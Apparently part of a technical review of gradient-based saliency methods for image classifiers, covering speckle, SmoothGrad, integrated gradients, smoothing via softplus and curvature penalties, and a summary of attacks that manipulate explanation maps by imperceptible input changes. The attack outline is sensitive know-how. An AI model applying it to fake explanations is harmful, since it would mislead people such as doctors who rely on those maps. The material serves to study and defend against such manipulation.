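If the noise is a *true description*, the scattered pixels matter to the network's output. The main evidence against this is the scores on the useless random patch. However, in the version of the experiment that compared explanation methods, every training image had the same patch. Because the patch never varied, training did not push the network to ignore changes in it, and the gradient measures the response to such changes. The scores may therefore describe the network's sensitivity correctly but still mislead anyone who reads them as evidence for the class.

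If *discontinuous gradients* cause the speckle, the map should change between pictures that look identical. The encoder measurements make this plausible, because in ResNet-50 the direction of the response usually departs from the prediction before its size does, well within one gray level. This explanation motivated SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and a related spectral account attributes the speckle to the high frequencies that kinks introduce. But a single map can be speckled without jumps between inputs, since a linear classifier has no kinks and its weights can still vary wildly from pixel to pixel.

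*Saturation* explains why a map misses important pixels better than it explains why a map marks unimportant ones. It could contribute to the second problem indirectly, because software usually rescales a map before displaying it, and weak background scores look brighter when the scores on the object are small. When a network saturates, its output changes far more than the gradient predicts. In random directions, the encoders' outputs changed only slightly more than predicted, and only over a short distance. In their most sensitive direction, the outputs changed less than predicted.

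Kim and colleagues propose that irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs. They took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, marked the outline of each object, and blanked out the network's internal activations a few at a time. Blanking activations on the object reduced the correct class's lead much more than blanking those on the background. Yet the network seemed to keep background and object features about equally often. They judged this by looking at activation maps and left a numerical test to future work. In a larger network, Inception v4, they also saw small background gradients in the late layers grow as the backward pass multiplied them toward the input.

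Their remedy, RectGrad, lets the gradient through a unit only if the unit's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold, often set so high that only the top 2% pass. To test it, they replaced the pixels each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. They repeated this with the lowest-ranked pixels. Lower scores are better in both columns.

| Ranking of pixels | Replacing the highest-ranked | Replacing the lowest-ranked |
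|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Saliency map | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |

The plain saliency map did no better than a random order. RectGrad did better, mostly at finding pixels that can be discarded. Its advantage doesn't show why the plain maps are noisy, because a strict threshold removes weak scores whatever caused them. RectGrad also changes the ReLU's backward rule, so its result is no longer the gradient.

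The four explanations are not mutually exclusive. Irrelevant features are the best-supported explanation for small image classifiers, while unstable gradients are better supported in large trained encoders.

### What a single gradient can rule out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, approach the problem from the reader's side. Their paper first appeared in 2025, with a different definition of "informative". Suppose someone knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions F, and then learns its output at one input x₀. The functions in F that fit this output form the set F_predict. An explanation such as the gradient at x₀ narrows the set to F_explain. For a random sample S of other inputs, the explanation is informative if

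P(F_explain produces fewer sets of outputs on S than F_predict does) > 0

In other words, there must be some chance that the explanation rules out a set of predictions on other inputs that was possible before.

The gradient of a linear function is informative because the slope and one output determine the whole function. It stops being informative if we allow tiny wiggles. Let F contain every differentiable function that stays within some small ε of a linear one. For any finite sample, there is almost surely a small ball around x₀ that contains none of the sampled inputs. Inside the ball, we can change the function to have any slope that F allows at x₀, then join it smoothly to the original outside. The outputs on the sample stay the same, so knowing the gradient at x₀ doesn't rule out any outputs that functions in F can produce on the sample.

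The same construction works for all differentiable functions, even with a limit on how steep they can be, and a related one works for all polynomials. Günther and colleagues prove that collecting any finite number of gradients doesn't help. What does help is a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Gradients are informative if their length has a bound and if, for some fixed β,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖

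for every pair of inputs x and y. They are also informative for polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients.

A ReLU network violates the inequality at every kink that changes its slope. Gradients are still informative about piecewise-linear functions on a known grid, because the reader knows which cell x₀ lies in. The slope and output at x₀ determine the function throughout that cell, and a random sample has some chance of landing there. If the kinks could be anywhere and the network could be any size, a few extra units could tilt the function in a tiny region around x₀, as the wiggles do.

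Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative again for functions of limited steepness if the explanation also gives a radius around the input x₀ and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. For a ReLU network, the distance to the nearest kink is such a radius, because the gradient doesn't change at all within it. This is a practical reason to report that distance with every gradient.

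Their standard is strict, because an explanation fails if it cannot rule out any predictions with certainty, even when it makes some much less likely. But it is also lenient, because an explanation passes even if it restricts the function only in a neighbourhood too small to be useful, which the encoder measurements suggest would often be the case. The theory also covers only tabular data, and the negative results are about a reader who cannot run the model, since anyone who can run it can test the gradient directly.

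### Testing one gradient

The test starts with the change that needs explaining, such as replacing the dog with background. If x is the original picture and d is the edited picture minus x, the test uses about 100 evenly spaced points x + td, with t running from 0 to 1.

1. Count the activation flips, the times that a unit switches on or off between one point and the next. Comparing only the two ends can miss units that switch several times. If the count rises sharply with a finer spacing, the points were too far apart.
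2. Compute the gradient at each point and plot its cosine with the gradient at x against distance. A cosine near 1 means that the two maps have the same pattern, and one near 0 means that they are unrelated. The cosine ignores length and is undefined for a zero gradient, so the plot should also show each gradient's length.
3. Multiply each derivative at x by the matching entry of td, add the results, and compare this prediction with the actual change in the score. The distance at which the error passes 10% is a reasonable one to report. At very short distances rounding can dominate the comparison, and 64-bit numbers help.

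The third check matters most, and the other two help explain a failure. The table shows all three applied to the functions used so far.

| Function | Change in x | Flips | Slope at start and end | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-kink function | 2 to 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ten tent maps | 0.3005 to 0.3505 | 51 | −1,024 and 1,024 | −51.2 | 0.62 |
| g, with 1,000 units | 0.3005 to 0.3505 | 50 | 0.300 and 0.350 | 0.0150 | 0.0163 |

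The one-kink function has the fewest flips, yet its gradient misses the whole effect. The tent maps and g have almost the same number of flips, but the gradient's prediction is 8% too low for g, while for the tent maps it has the wrong sign and is about 80 times too large. Comparing the two ends isn't enough to count flips, because only seven units cause all 51 of the tent maps' flips and the comparison can show at most one change per unit.

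The pattern of failure also suggests what to try next. If the cosine drops quickly and keeps jumping around, the gradients are unstable and averaging them may help. If the gradient at x is close to zero but grows further along the line, the score is saturated, and averaging gradients close to x won't help. If the prediction fails but the cosine stays high, the map still ranks the pixels roughly correctly, but its scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

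## Averaging gradients over noise or along a path

When a gradient is accurate over too short a distance to be useful, averaging gradients from many inputs may help. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients use different sets of inputs, so their averages measure different things, and both methods depend on settings the user must choose.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved a photograph a tiny distance in a random direction and plotted one pixel's derivatives along the way. The first and last pictures looked identical, and the network classified every picture between them correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated sharply. They argued that an average over a neighbourhood would mean more than the gradient at a single point, and proposed

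SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + ε₁) + ∇f(x + ε₂) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)]

where f is the class score and each ε is a fresh set of random numbers, one per pixel, from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each noisy copy needs its own backward pass.

They tried this on Inception v3, an image classifier, with ImageNet photographs. Setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values removed much of the speckle and kept the outline of the object. The maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye because nobody knew what the correct maps were, and they accepted that the speckle might faithfully describe the network.

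### The gradient of a blurred function

Suppose we replace the score at each input with the average score over its noisy copies:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

This blurs the function. Moving x shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount, so the change in the average score is the average of the changes:

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so apart from sampling error it gives the gradient of the blurred function, which describes a neighbourhood of x whose size depends on σ. The equation holds despite the kinks in a ReLU network, because Gaussian noise has zero probability of landing on one and the network's slopes are bounded. But averaging absolute or squared gradients instead of signed ones generally doesn't give the gradient of f_σ.

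In the one-kink function, the slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it, so SmoothGrad at x = 2 is the probability that a noisy copy lands below 1. With σ = 1, this is 0.159. With σ = 0.1, the kink is ten standard deviations away and the result is practically 0, the same as the plain gradient. No σ can raise it above 0.5, since half the copies land above 2, where the function is flat. SmoothGrad can detect saturation if the noise reaches past the flat part, but it won't recover the full effect of moving x from 0 to 2.

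Averaging over a finite number of noisy copies adds sampling error. With σ = 1 and 50 copies, about eight land below the kink, and the standard error of the average gradient is 0.05. The error is much larger when slopes are steep. In the ten tent maps, noise with σ = 0.01 blurs the zigzag into an almost flat line at 0.5, so the blurred slope near x = 0.3 is almost 0. But each copy has a slope of 1,024 or −1,024, so an average of 50 is typically off by about 145. Reducing the error to 1 would take about a million copies.

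### The same slopes without gradients

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, connected SmoothGrad to LIME, a method that changes an input at random, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Their variant, C-LIME, uses Gaussian noise and fits a linear function by ordinary least squares. They proved that with unlimited samples both methods give feature i the score

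cov(f(a), aᵢ) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input and cov is the covariance. This is the slope of the best linear fit to the outputs around x. For the one-kink function, regressing the outputs on inputs drawn from around x = 2 with σ = 1 gives 0.159 again. The formula contains no derivatives, so the software's convention at a kink can't affect it.

Gradients are still the practical choice for images. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of perturbed copies of the input grows only logarithmically with the number of features for SmoothGrad, but at least linearly for C-LIME. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and C-LIME's least-squares fit needs at least that many outputs to determine a slope for each one.

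Agarwal and colleagues also proved that SmoothGrad is robust to small changes in the input. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, moving the input a distance d changes the expected map by at most a constant times Gd/σ, so doubling σ halves the bound. Their constant of 1/2 is too small, since the noise-averaged slope of f(x) = |x| changes near zero at a rate of 0.80/σ. A constant of 0.80 works in general. The plain gradient has no such bound because it jumps at kinks.

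Their experiments were small, with at most 15 features and networks with two hidden layers of ten units each. The two methods nearly agreed after about 100 samples. The proof covers functions with kinks, but the experiments didn't test the theorem on them because the networks used ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues average along a line instead. With x as the input and x′ as the baseline, feature i receives

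IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the feature's average derivative along the line from the baseline to the input. For the one-kink function with x = 2 and baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output.

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Kinks don't break it because the output, as a function of α alone, is continuous and made of straight pieces. Within a piece, the output changes by its slope times the width of the piece, and the chain rule gives that slope as the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ over all features. Each piece starts where the last one ended, so these changes add up to the total change. The kinks take up no length, so whatever derivative the software reports there doesn't affect the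 integral.

A line can also run along a kink instead of crossing it. This happens with max(a, b), coded as b + ReLU(a − b), when the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). The ReLU's input is zero along the whole line, so the scores are s for a and 1 − s for b, where s is the derivative the software uses for ReLU at zero. The total is correct for any s, but the default of 0 gives b all the credit, even though swapping the two features doesn't change the output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that scores are also unstable near such a line. For |a − b| with the same baseline, an input just to one side of (1, 1) has scores close to 1 and −1, and an input just to the other side has them reversed, although the output is close to zero at both.

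Attribution scores can depend on the path chosen, and the straight line is only one option. For min(a, b) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to a, because a is smaller along the whole line. Changing one feature at a time and averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective". They also argued that only path-based methods have a certain set of desirable properties, including completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that their argument doesn't establish this, because the theorem it relies on covers only functions that never decrease. They repaired the claim by also requiring that no feature receive a negative score if the output never decreases along any direct path to the input.

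### Coarse grids, bad baselines and noisy paths

Software replaces the integral with an average over m points. The original formula uses α = 1/m, 2/m, … , 1. For the one-kink function with 20 steps, nine points fall on the slope and one lands exactly on the kink, where the software returns a gradient of 0, so the score is 0.9 instead of 1. Placing each point in the middle of its step gives exactly 1 for this function. The tent maps need a much finer grid. Their output rises by 0.62 between x = 0.3005 and x = 0.3505, but 20 steps give a score of 5.12.

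Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the actual change in output, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the two values and adding steps if they differ. Doubling the steps and comparing the maps is also worthwhile, because errors in individual scores can cancel in the total.

Completeness doesn't protect against a bad baseline. At x = 2, the one-kink function gives a score of 1 from baseline 0, 2 from baseline −1 and 0 from baseline 1.5. All three are correct, but each compares x = 2 with a different input. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, which gives every black pixel a score of zero, so a black ball on a white background can't receive any credit. A near-zero class score isn't enough to make a baseline neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a slightly altered picture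 of a microscope can have a score of zero for "elephant", and with that picture as the baseline, the map would partly show the microscope.

Some users average over several baselines, such as a black and a white image or a random set of training images. The scores then add up to f(x) minus the average output at the baselines. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) compared baselines by replacing the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random values and measuring how fast the class score fell. For one network, DenseNet121, a black baseline scored 23.6 and a random-noise baseline scored 21.5, where lower numbers mean a faster fall. Averaging over five noise baselines also gave 21.5, so changing the kind of baseline mattered more than using several.

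Integrated gradients can produce a noisy map even when the integral is exact. Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so two pixels with scores of 100 and −99 satisfy it as well as two with scores of 1 and 0. The straight path also passes through dimmed versions of the photograph that may look unlike anything in the training data. Smilkov and colleagues found that averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input made the maps cleaner. The averaged scores add up to f_σ(x) − f(x′), where f_σ(x) is the network's average output over the noisy copies.

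### SmoothTaylor and NoiseGrad

Goh and colleagues proposed SmoothTaylor as a link between the two averages. They start from a first-order approximation of f(x) made at a nearby point z, and average it over R noisy copies of the input:

SmoothTaylorᵢ = (1/R) × the sum over all z of (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ(z), with z = x + ε

This method multiplies derivatives by a displacement, as integrated gradients does, and samples a cloud of points instead of a line, as SmoothGrad does. The noise has to be large enough to reach many linear regions, so that fluctuations cancel, but small enough for the straight-line approximation to hold.

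Multiplying each gradient by its displacement makes the average measure curvature. The expected score is −σ² times the second derivative of the blurred function. For a linear function, every z has the same gradient and the displacements average to zero, so with enough samples every feature gets a score of zero, however large its weight. For the one-kink function at x = 2 with σ = 1, the expected score is 0.242. This is larger than the difference between f(2) and the average output of the noisy copies, which is 0.083, because SmoothTaylor extends the slope of 1 past the kink.

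Goh and colleagues report that SmoothTaylor produced less noisy maps than integrated gradients and identified influential regions better. For their best version, they chose σ separately for each image to optimise one of these measures, which gave it an advantage.

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) adds noise to the weights instead of the input. It multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1, computes the map for the altered network, and averages the maps from about ten such networks. In the one-kink function, multiplying the weight on x by 0.4 moves the kink from x = 1 to x = 2.5, which puts x = 2 on the slope. The average therefore describes a family of similar networks, which is a drawback if the aim is to explain one particular network. Bykov and colleagues suggest increasing the noise until the network has lost about 5% of its accuracy above chance. FusionGrad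 adds noise to both the weights and the inputs, with each noise level halved. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups these two methods with SmoothGrad, separately from methods that change the backward pass.

Bykov and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, where they knew which pixels belonged to the digit. Averaging improved how well the maps located the digit much more clearly than it improved their faithfulness, which is how well they predict the effect of changing pixels. The location score rose from 0.73 for plain gradients to 0.83 for both SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad and 0.84 for FusionGrad. The faithfulness score rose only from 0.34 for plain gradients to 0.35 for SmoothGrad, 0.36 for NoiseGrad and 0.37 for FusionGrad, with a spread of about 0.15.

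### How the result depends on the noise scale

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) treats the network's output as a sum of waves. Frequency here means how often the output rises and falls as a pixel's value changes, not how detailed the image is. Taking a gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, which amplifies high frequencies, while averaging over noise shrinks high frequencies most. Together they form a band-pass filter, which lets through a middle range of frequencies. For a wave in one pixel's value, signed SmoothGrad responds most strongly at a wavelength of 2πσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 15% of the pixel range, this wavelength is about 94% of the range, so the map mostly shows broad trends in the output as the pixel goes from dark to bright.

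Changing σ can therefore reverse a ranking of features by gradient magnitude. Suppose a network's output is the sum of g(a), the gently curving function with 1,000 units, and the ten composed tent maps applied to a second feature b. At a = 0.5005 and b = 0.3005, the plain gradient is 0.5 for a and −1,024 for b. With σ = 0.01 and enough copies, the SmoothGrad score is still 0.5 for a but practically 0 for b. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found pixels in ResNet-50 whose scores changed sign with the noise scale.

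They recommend averaging the squares of the gradients so that positive and negative slopes can't cancel. They scored several averages on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with the image classifier ViT-B/16. Insertion measures how quickly the class score rises as pixels are added in order of rank, and deletion measures how slowly it falls as pixels are removed in that order.

| Average | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
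|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, signed | 0.230 | 0.213 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.375 | 0.209 |
| SmoothGrad, squared, with σ chosen for each image | 0.412 | 0.170 |
| Average along a path, signed | 0.227 | 0.210 |
| Average along a path, squared | 0.401 | 0.186 |

Squaring improved insertion scores a lot and deletion scores less. However, the signed maps ranked pixels by signed value, so pixels with large negative values came last. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues had taken absolute values after averaging, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one have gradients of opposite sign. The table doesn't show whether squaring works better than taking absolute values after averaging.

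The average of the squared gradients measures how steep the function is around the input, whether or not the slopes add up to a net change in output. In the example with a and b, it is 0.25 for a and about a million for b. Mehrpanah and colleagues' formula for this average predicts that more noise will suppress rapid wiggles, but in the tent maps the average stays the same at every σ, as long as the noisy copies of the input remain between 0 and 1.

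Their other remedy averages the squared gradients over a range of noise scales. It had the lowest deletion score on ViT-B/16 (0.149), but the user still has to choose the range and the weight of each scale.

### Does averaging hide what the network does?

A smooth map conceals real jumps in the gradient of the network's score, but the blurred function may be the one that matters. Two photographs of the same dog differ slightly in every pixel, so someone who wants to know why the network recognises the dog probably doesn't care about a slope that holds for only a fraction of a gray level. Someone looking for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit with tiny changes should keep the raw gradient, because slopes at that scale matter for this purpose.

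The reply works only if the noise resembles variation that the user cares about. At 15% of the pixel range, σ is about 38 gray levels, far more than the rounding in an image file. Bykov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's recommended noise caused a significant drop in accuracy, so some of the averaged gradients come from pictures that the network gets wrong. Some copies aren't valid pictures, because the noise pushes pixel values outside the permitted range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) puts the share of such values at up to 12.6%, and for a completely black pixel it is half. Comparing the average score of the noisy copies with the original score shows how far the blurred function has moved from the original function. Replacing each ReLU with softplus also smooths the function, without sampling.

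### Choosing the settings and reporting them

| Choice | Starting point | What speaks for it | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale | The size of variation that matters, or 10% to 20% of the input range | More noise reaches past saturation, while less stays closer to the input | Maps at half and double the scale, and the average score of the noisy copies |
| Number of copies | 50 | Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number | The difference between two runs with separate noise |
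| Baseline | A realistic input without the feature in question | It makes the comparison one that the user cares about | Maps from at least two baselines, and the score at each |
| Steps | 50, each point in the middle of its step | More steps are worth the computation if the path has many kinks | The gap between the total and the true change, and the map with twice as many steps |
| Signs | Signed averages | They show the direction of the effect, while squares show steepness in either direction | Whether absolute values or squares came before or after averaging |

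To summarise how similar two maps are, it is enough to report the rank correlation between their scores and the share of the top 5% of pixels that they have in common. These numbers support a conclusion such as "the network relies on the dog's ears" if it holds at every reasonable setting. If it holds at only one, the conclusion should name that setting.

Sarpong and Commey recommend that authors report their assumptions, including the reference input, the path and the noise distribution, and offer a ten-item checklist. They cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even a map that is stable across reference inputs, paths and noise distributions may not depend on what the network learned, and checking this requires a randomisation test.

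## Smoothing the network itself, and defending against manipulated maps

Someone who knows a network's weights can turn the saliency map for a photograph into a picture of their choice by changing the photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, while leaving the network's output almost unchanged. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, produced a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". A doctor who relied on such a map could be misled.

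The attack exploits kinks, where a small step hardly changes the output but can transform the gradient. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give a network with two units in which this is easy to see:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2)

At (1, −1.01) only the second unit is on. The output is 1.421 and the gradient is (0.71, −0.71). At (1, −0.99) both units are on, the output is 1.414 and the gradient is (1.41, 0). The output falls by half a percent between these points, but the second feature's gradient goes from the same magnitude as the first's to zero.

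### How the attack works

The attacker starts with a picture x and a target map hᵗ, and searches for an altered picture x′ that makes this sum small:

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

Here h is the saliency map and g is the network's output. The first term brings the map closer to the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and γ sets the balance between them. Dombrowski and colleagues minimised the sum by gradient descent on the pixels, moving any invalid pixel value back into the permitted range after each step.

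Descent has to know how the map changes as the picture changes. For a gradient map this is a second derivative, which is zero everywhere inside a linear region. Suppose the attacker wants the one-kink function to report a slope of 1 at x = 1.2, where the true slope is 0. Small moves leave the slope at 0, so descent has no direction to follow, even though the kink is only 0.2 away. The attackers therefore replaced every ReLU with softplus while they searched:

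softplus(z) = (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βz))

With β = 10, the slope at x = 1.2 is 0.12 and rises as x falls, so descent moves x down toward the kink. Once x is just below 1, the real slope is 1, but the output has barely changed. During most searches they raised β from 10 to 100, which brought the stand-in closer to the original ReLU network, and then tested the finished picture on that network.

They attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16, an image classifier, using 100 ImageNet photographs per method. The methods included the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backward through the layers by fixed rules. The target was the map of another randomly chosen photograph. The altered maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. The predicted class never changed, and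 the median change in the vector of class probabilities was around 0.001. Gradient maps were about as easy to manipulate in three other networks.

Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou had earlier shown that small changes could scramble a map, but they did not steer it toward a target. Sarpong and Commey summarise both results by saying that the change in the map can be arbitrarily large. That is too strong for the plain gradient of a fixed ReLU network. Such a network has finitely many linear regions and therefore finitely many gradients, so the change is bounded, though it can still be large enough to make the map useless.

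An applicant could alter an input in this way to make a fair decision look discriminatory. The owner of a model could instead alter the model so that it behaves the same on real data but produces innocent-looking maps. The defences below deal only with altered inputs.

### Why curvature matters

Inputs that give the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a hiking map, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. For a photograph with 150,528 values, an attacker can keep one output fixed and still move the input in 150,527 independent directions along the surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move changes the gradient's direction a lot. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where its curvature is infinite.

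Softplus rounds off these corners. For a softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

change in the gradient's direction ≤ β × C × d

where d is the shortest distance between the two inputs along the surface. The constant C depends on the weights, and in the proof it also contains the reciprocal of the smallest gradient length nearby. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the score is saturated. It can also be weak for two pictures that look identical, because the route along a folded surface may be much longer than the straight line between them.

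### Softplus after training

The bound shrinks in proportion to β, which suggests defending the map by replacing the network's ReLUs with softplus when computing it, while still making predictions with the original network. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 worked well. As they lowered β, the maps of manipulated pictures stopped resembling the target and moved back toward the original map.

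For the one-kink function, the smoothed gradient is 1/(1 + e^(β(x − 1))). At x = 2, this is 0.269 with β = 1 and about 0.00005 with β = 10. Like SmoothGrad, softplus reveals saturation only if the smoothing is wide enough to reach the kink.

The similarity is exact for a network with a single ReLU. Softplus is the average of ReLU over noise from a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of about 1.81/β. The value 0.269 is therefore the probability that a noisy copy of x = 2 falls below 1. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gives 0.29. When the unit has many inputs, the equality requires the noise along the unit's weights to be logistic. The published proof assumes this, but adding independent logistic noise to each pixel generally doesn't meet the requirement, because a weighted sum of logistic variables is usually not logistic.

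The equality does not hold in deeper networks. SmoothGrad sends each noisy input through the whole network and averages at the end, whereas each softplus unit averages separately and passes the result to the next layer. Ten ReLUs in a row give the same result as one, so at x = 0, averaging over logistic noise with β = 1 gives an output of 0.69 and a slope of 0.5. Ten softplus units in a row give an output of 2.40 and a slope of 0.09. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) identified this upward drift in the output, which equals ln(n + 1)/β for n units, and added a normalising term to softplus to remove it. The term keeps the output at 0, but the slope still halves with each layer.

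The result also depends on how the network is written. Writing the one-kink function as 1 − ReLU(10(1 − x))/10 doesn't change the function, but with β = 1 it changes the smoothed gradient at x = 2 from 0.269 to 0.00005. The 2020 paper shows that, in general, rescaling the weights and biases converts a softplus network with one β into an identical network with another. A β that works for one network may therefore be wrong for the next. For DenseNet-121, the attackers had to start from β = 30 because at smaller values the softplus map didn't resemble the ReLU map. SmoothGrad avoids this problem because it depends only on the function the network computes.

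A softplus map made after training explains a substitute network. Running the substitute on the same picture and on a test set is worth doing before trusting the map. If the substitute predicts a different class for the picture, the map explains a decision the real network didn't make.

### When the attacker knows about the smoothing

An attacker who expects softplus can attack the smoothed map directly, without a stand-in, because softplus has a second derivative. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this with β = 0.8. The smoothed maps resembled their targets less than unsmoothed maps did, and the changes to the pictures were about as visible or slightly more so. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but required 10 to 50 backward passes instead of one.

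This evidence is encouraging but limited. Most of the attacks on softplus maps ran for 500 steps, compared with 1,500 for the unsmoothed maps, so longer attacks might do better. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) compared SmoothGrad with a version that draws its noise from a uniform distribution, and neither was more robust on every measure.

### Training a smoother network

Smoothing during training has a different purpose. The softplus network then makes the predictions too, so its plain gradient describes the network in use.

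In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues started from a more general bound, which also covers small changes in the output:

change in the gradient ≤ H × L

L is the length of a path between the two inputs, and H is the largest size of the Hessian (the table of all second derivatives) anywhere on that path. The bound follows from adding up the gradient's changes along the path. Three methods were used to reduce H. Weight decay penalises large weights, softplus limits the curvature of each unit to β/4, and the third method adds the squared size of the Hessian to the training loss. Computing the full Hessian would take one backward pass per pixel, so the third method estimates its size from the gradient's change along a random direction. Using one direction per image gave an average error of only 6%.

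Weight decay also helps a ReLU network, even though the network's Hessian is zero inside each linear region and undefined at the kinks. The change in gradient between two inputs is the sum of the jumps at the kinks on the path between them, and smaller weights lower the upper bound on each jump.

They trained one small convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings. They then added Gaussian noise to the test images and measured the correlation between the gradient maps before and after. The table gives results for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, or about six gray levels.

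| Activation | Weight decay | Hessian penalty | Accuracy | Correlation of maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | none | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | none | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| ReLU | 0.005 | none | 86.1% | 0.62 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | none | 81.4% | 0.64 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | none | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.0005 | none | 86.8% | 0.63 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 0.73 |
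| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁴ | 86.5% | 0.88 |

Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability. The weaker Hessian penalty then gave the best trade-off in the table, raising the correlation from 0.49 to 0.73 while lowering accuracy by about half a percentage point.

The theoretical limit is far too loose to certify a particular map. For six fully connected layers with a weight norm of 30 each and β = 10, the limit on the Hessian is about 10¹⁸. The unregularised softplus network had an average weight norm of about 30, but its measured Hessian averaged about 500. The experiments also used random noise, which is a much weaker test than an optimised attack.

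Stability also differs between explanation methods. In the original ReLU network, the correlation was 0.32 for the plain gradient, 0.53 for integrated gradients and 0.91 for LRP. LRP's higher correlation doesn't show that it is more faithful, since a method that ignored the network and drew the outlines of objects would also be very stable.

Other training methods are also meant to reduce this curvature. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* adds a penalty that works with ReLU networks and takes less computation than adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to fool it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that a sufficiently large learning rate by itself tends to produce networks with low input curvature. If so, people who can choose how to train the model could get steadier maps with almost no extra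 effort.

### How sharp bends produce speckled maps

Speckle appears within a single map, unlike instability, which is a difference between two maps. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trace speckle to sharp bends in the network's function.

They treat a saliency map as a sum of waves across the picture. Broad patches correspond to low frequencies and pixel-to-pixel speckle to high ones. The expected frequency is

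EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where ω is the frequency and S(ω) is the map's power at that frequency. A lower value means a smoother map. They replace the scores with ranks before computing it, so the overall size of the gradient has no effect.

A different kind of frequency describes how rapidly the network's output bends as a pixel's value changes. The two kinds are connected because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so moving across the picture is a little like gradually changing the value of a single pixel. Where that change crosses a sharp bend in the network's function, the derivative jumps and neighbouring pixels receive very different scores. According to the paper's theorem, a network with more power at high frequencies produces gradient maps with more speckle. The proof replaces the network with a kernel (a fixed measure of similarity between inputs), uses only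 one training example, and assumes pictures without sharp edges, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

Mehrpanah and colleagues trained simple convolutional networks with ReLU and with softplus at various values of β. They used Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), at two main image sizes. They stopped training at a set accuracy, between 60% and 80% depending on the dataset, so that poorly trained networks wouldn't distort the comparison. Across ten random starts for each dataset, the expected frequency rose on average with β and approached the value for ReLU. Depth made little difference, while batch normalisation added a lot of high-frequency power.

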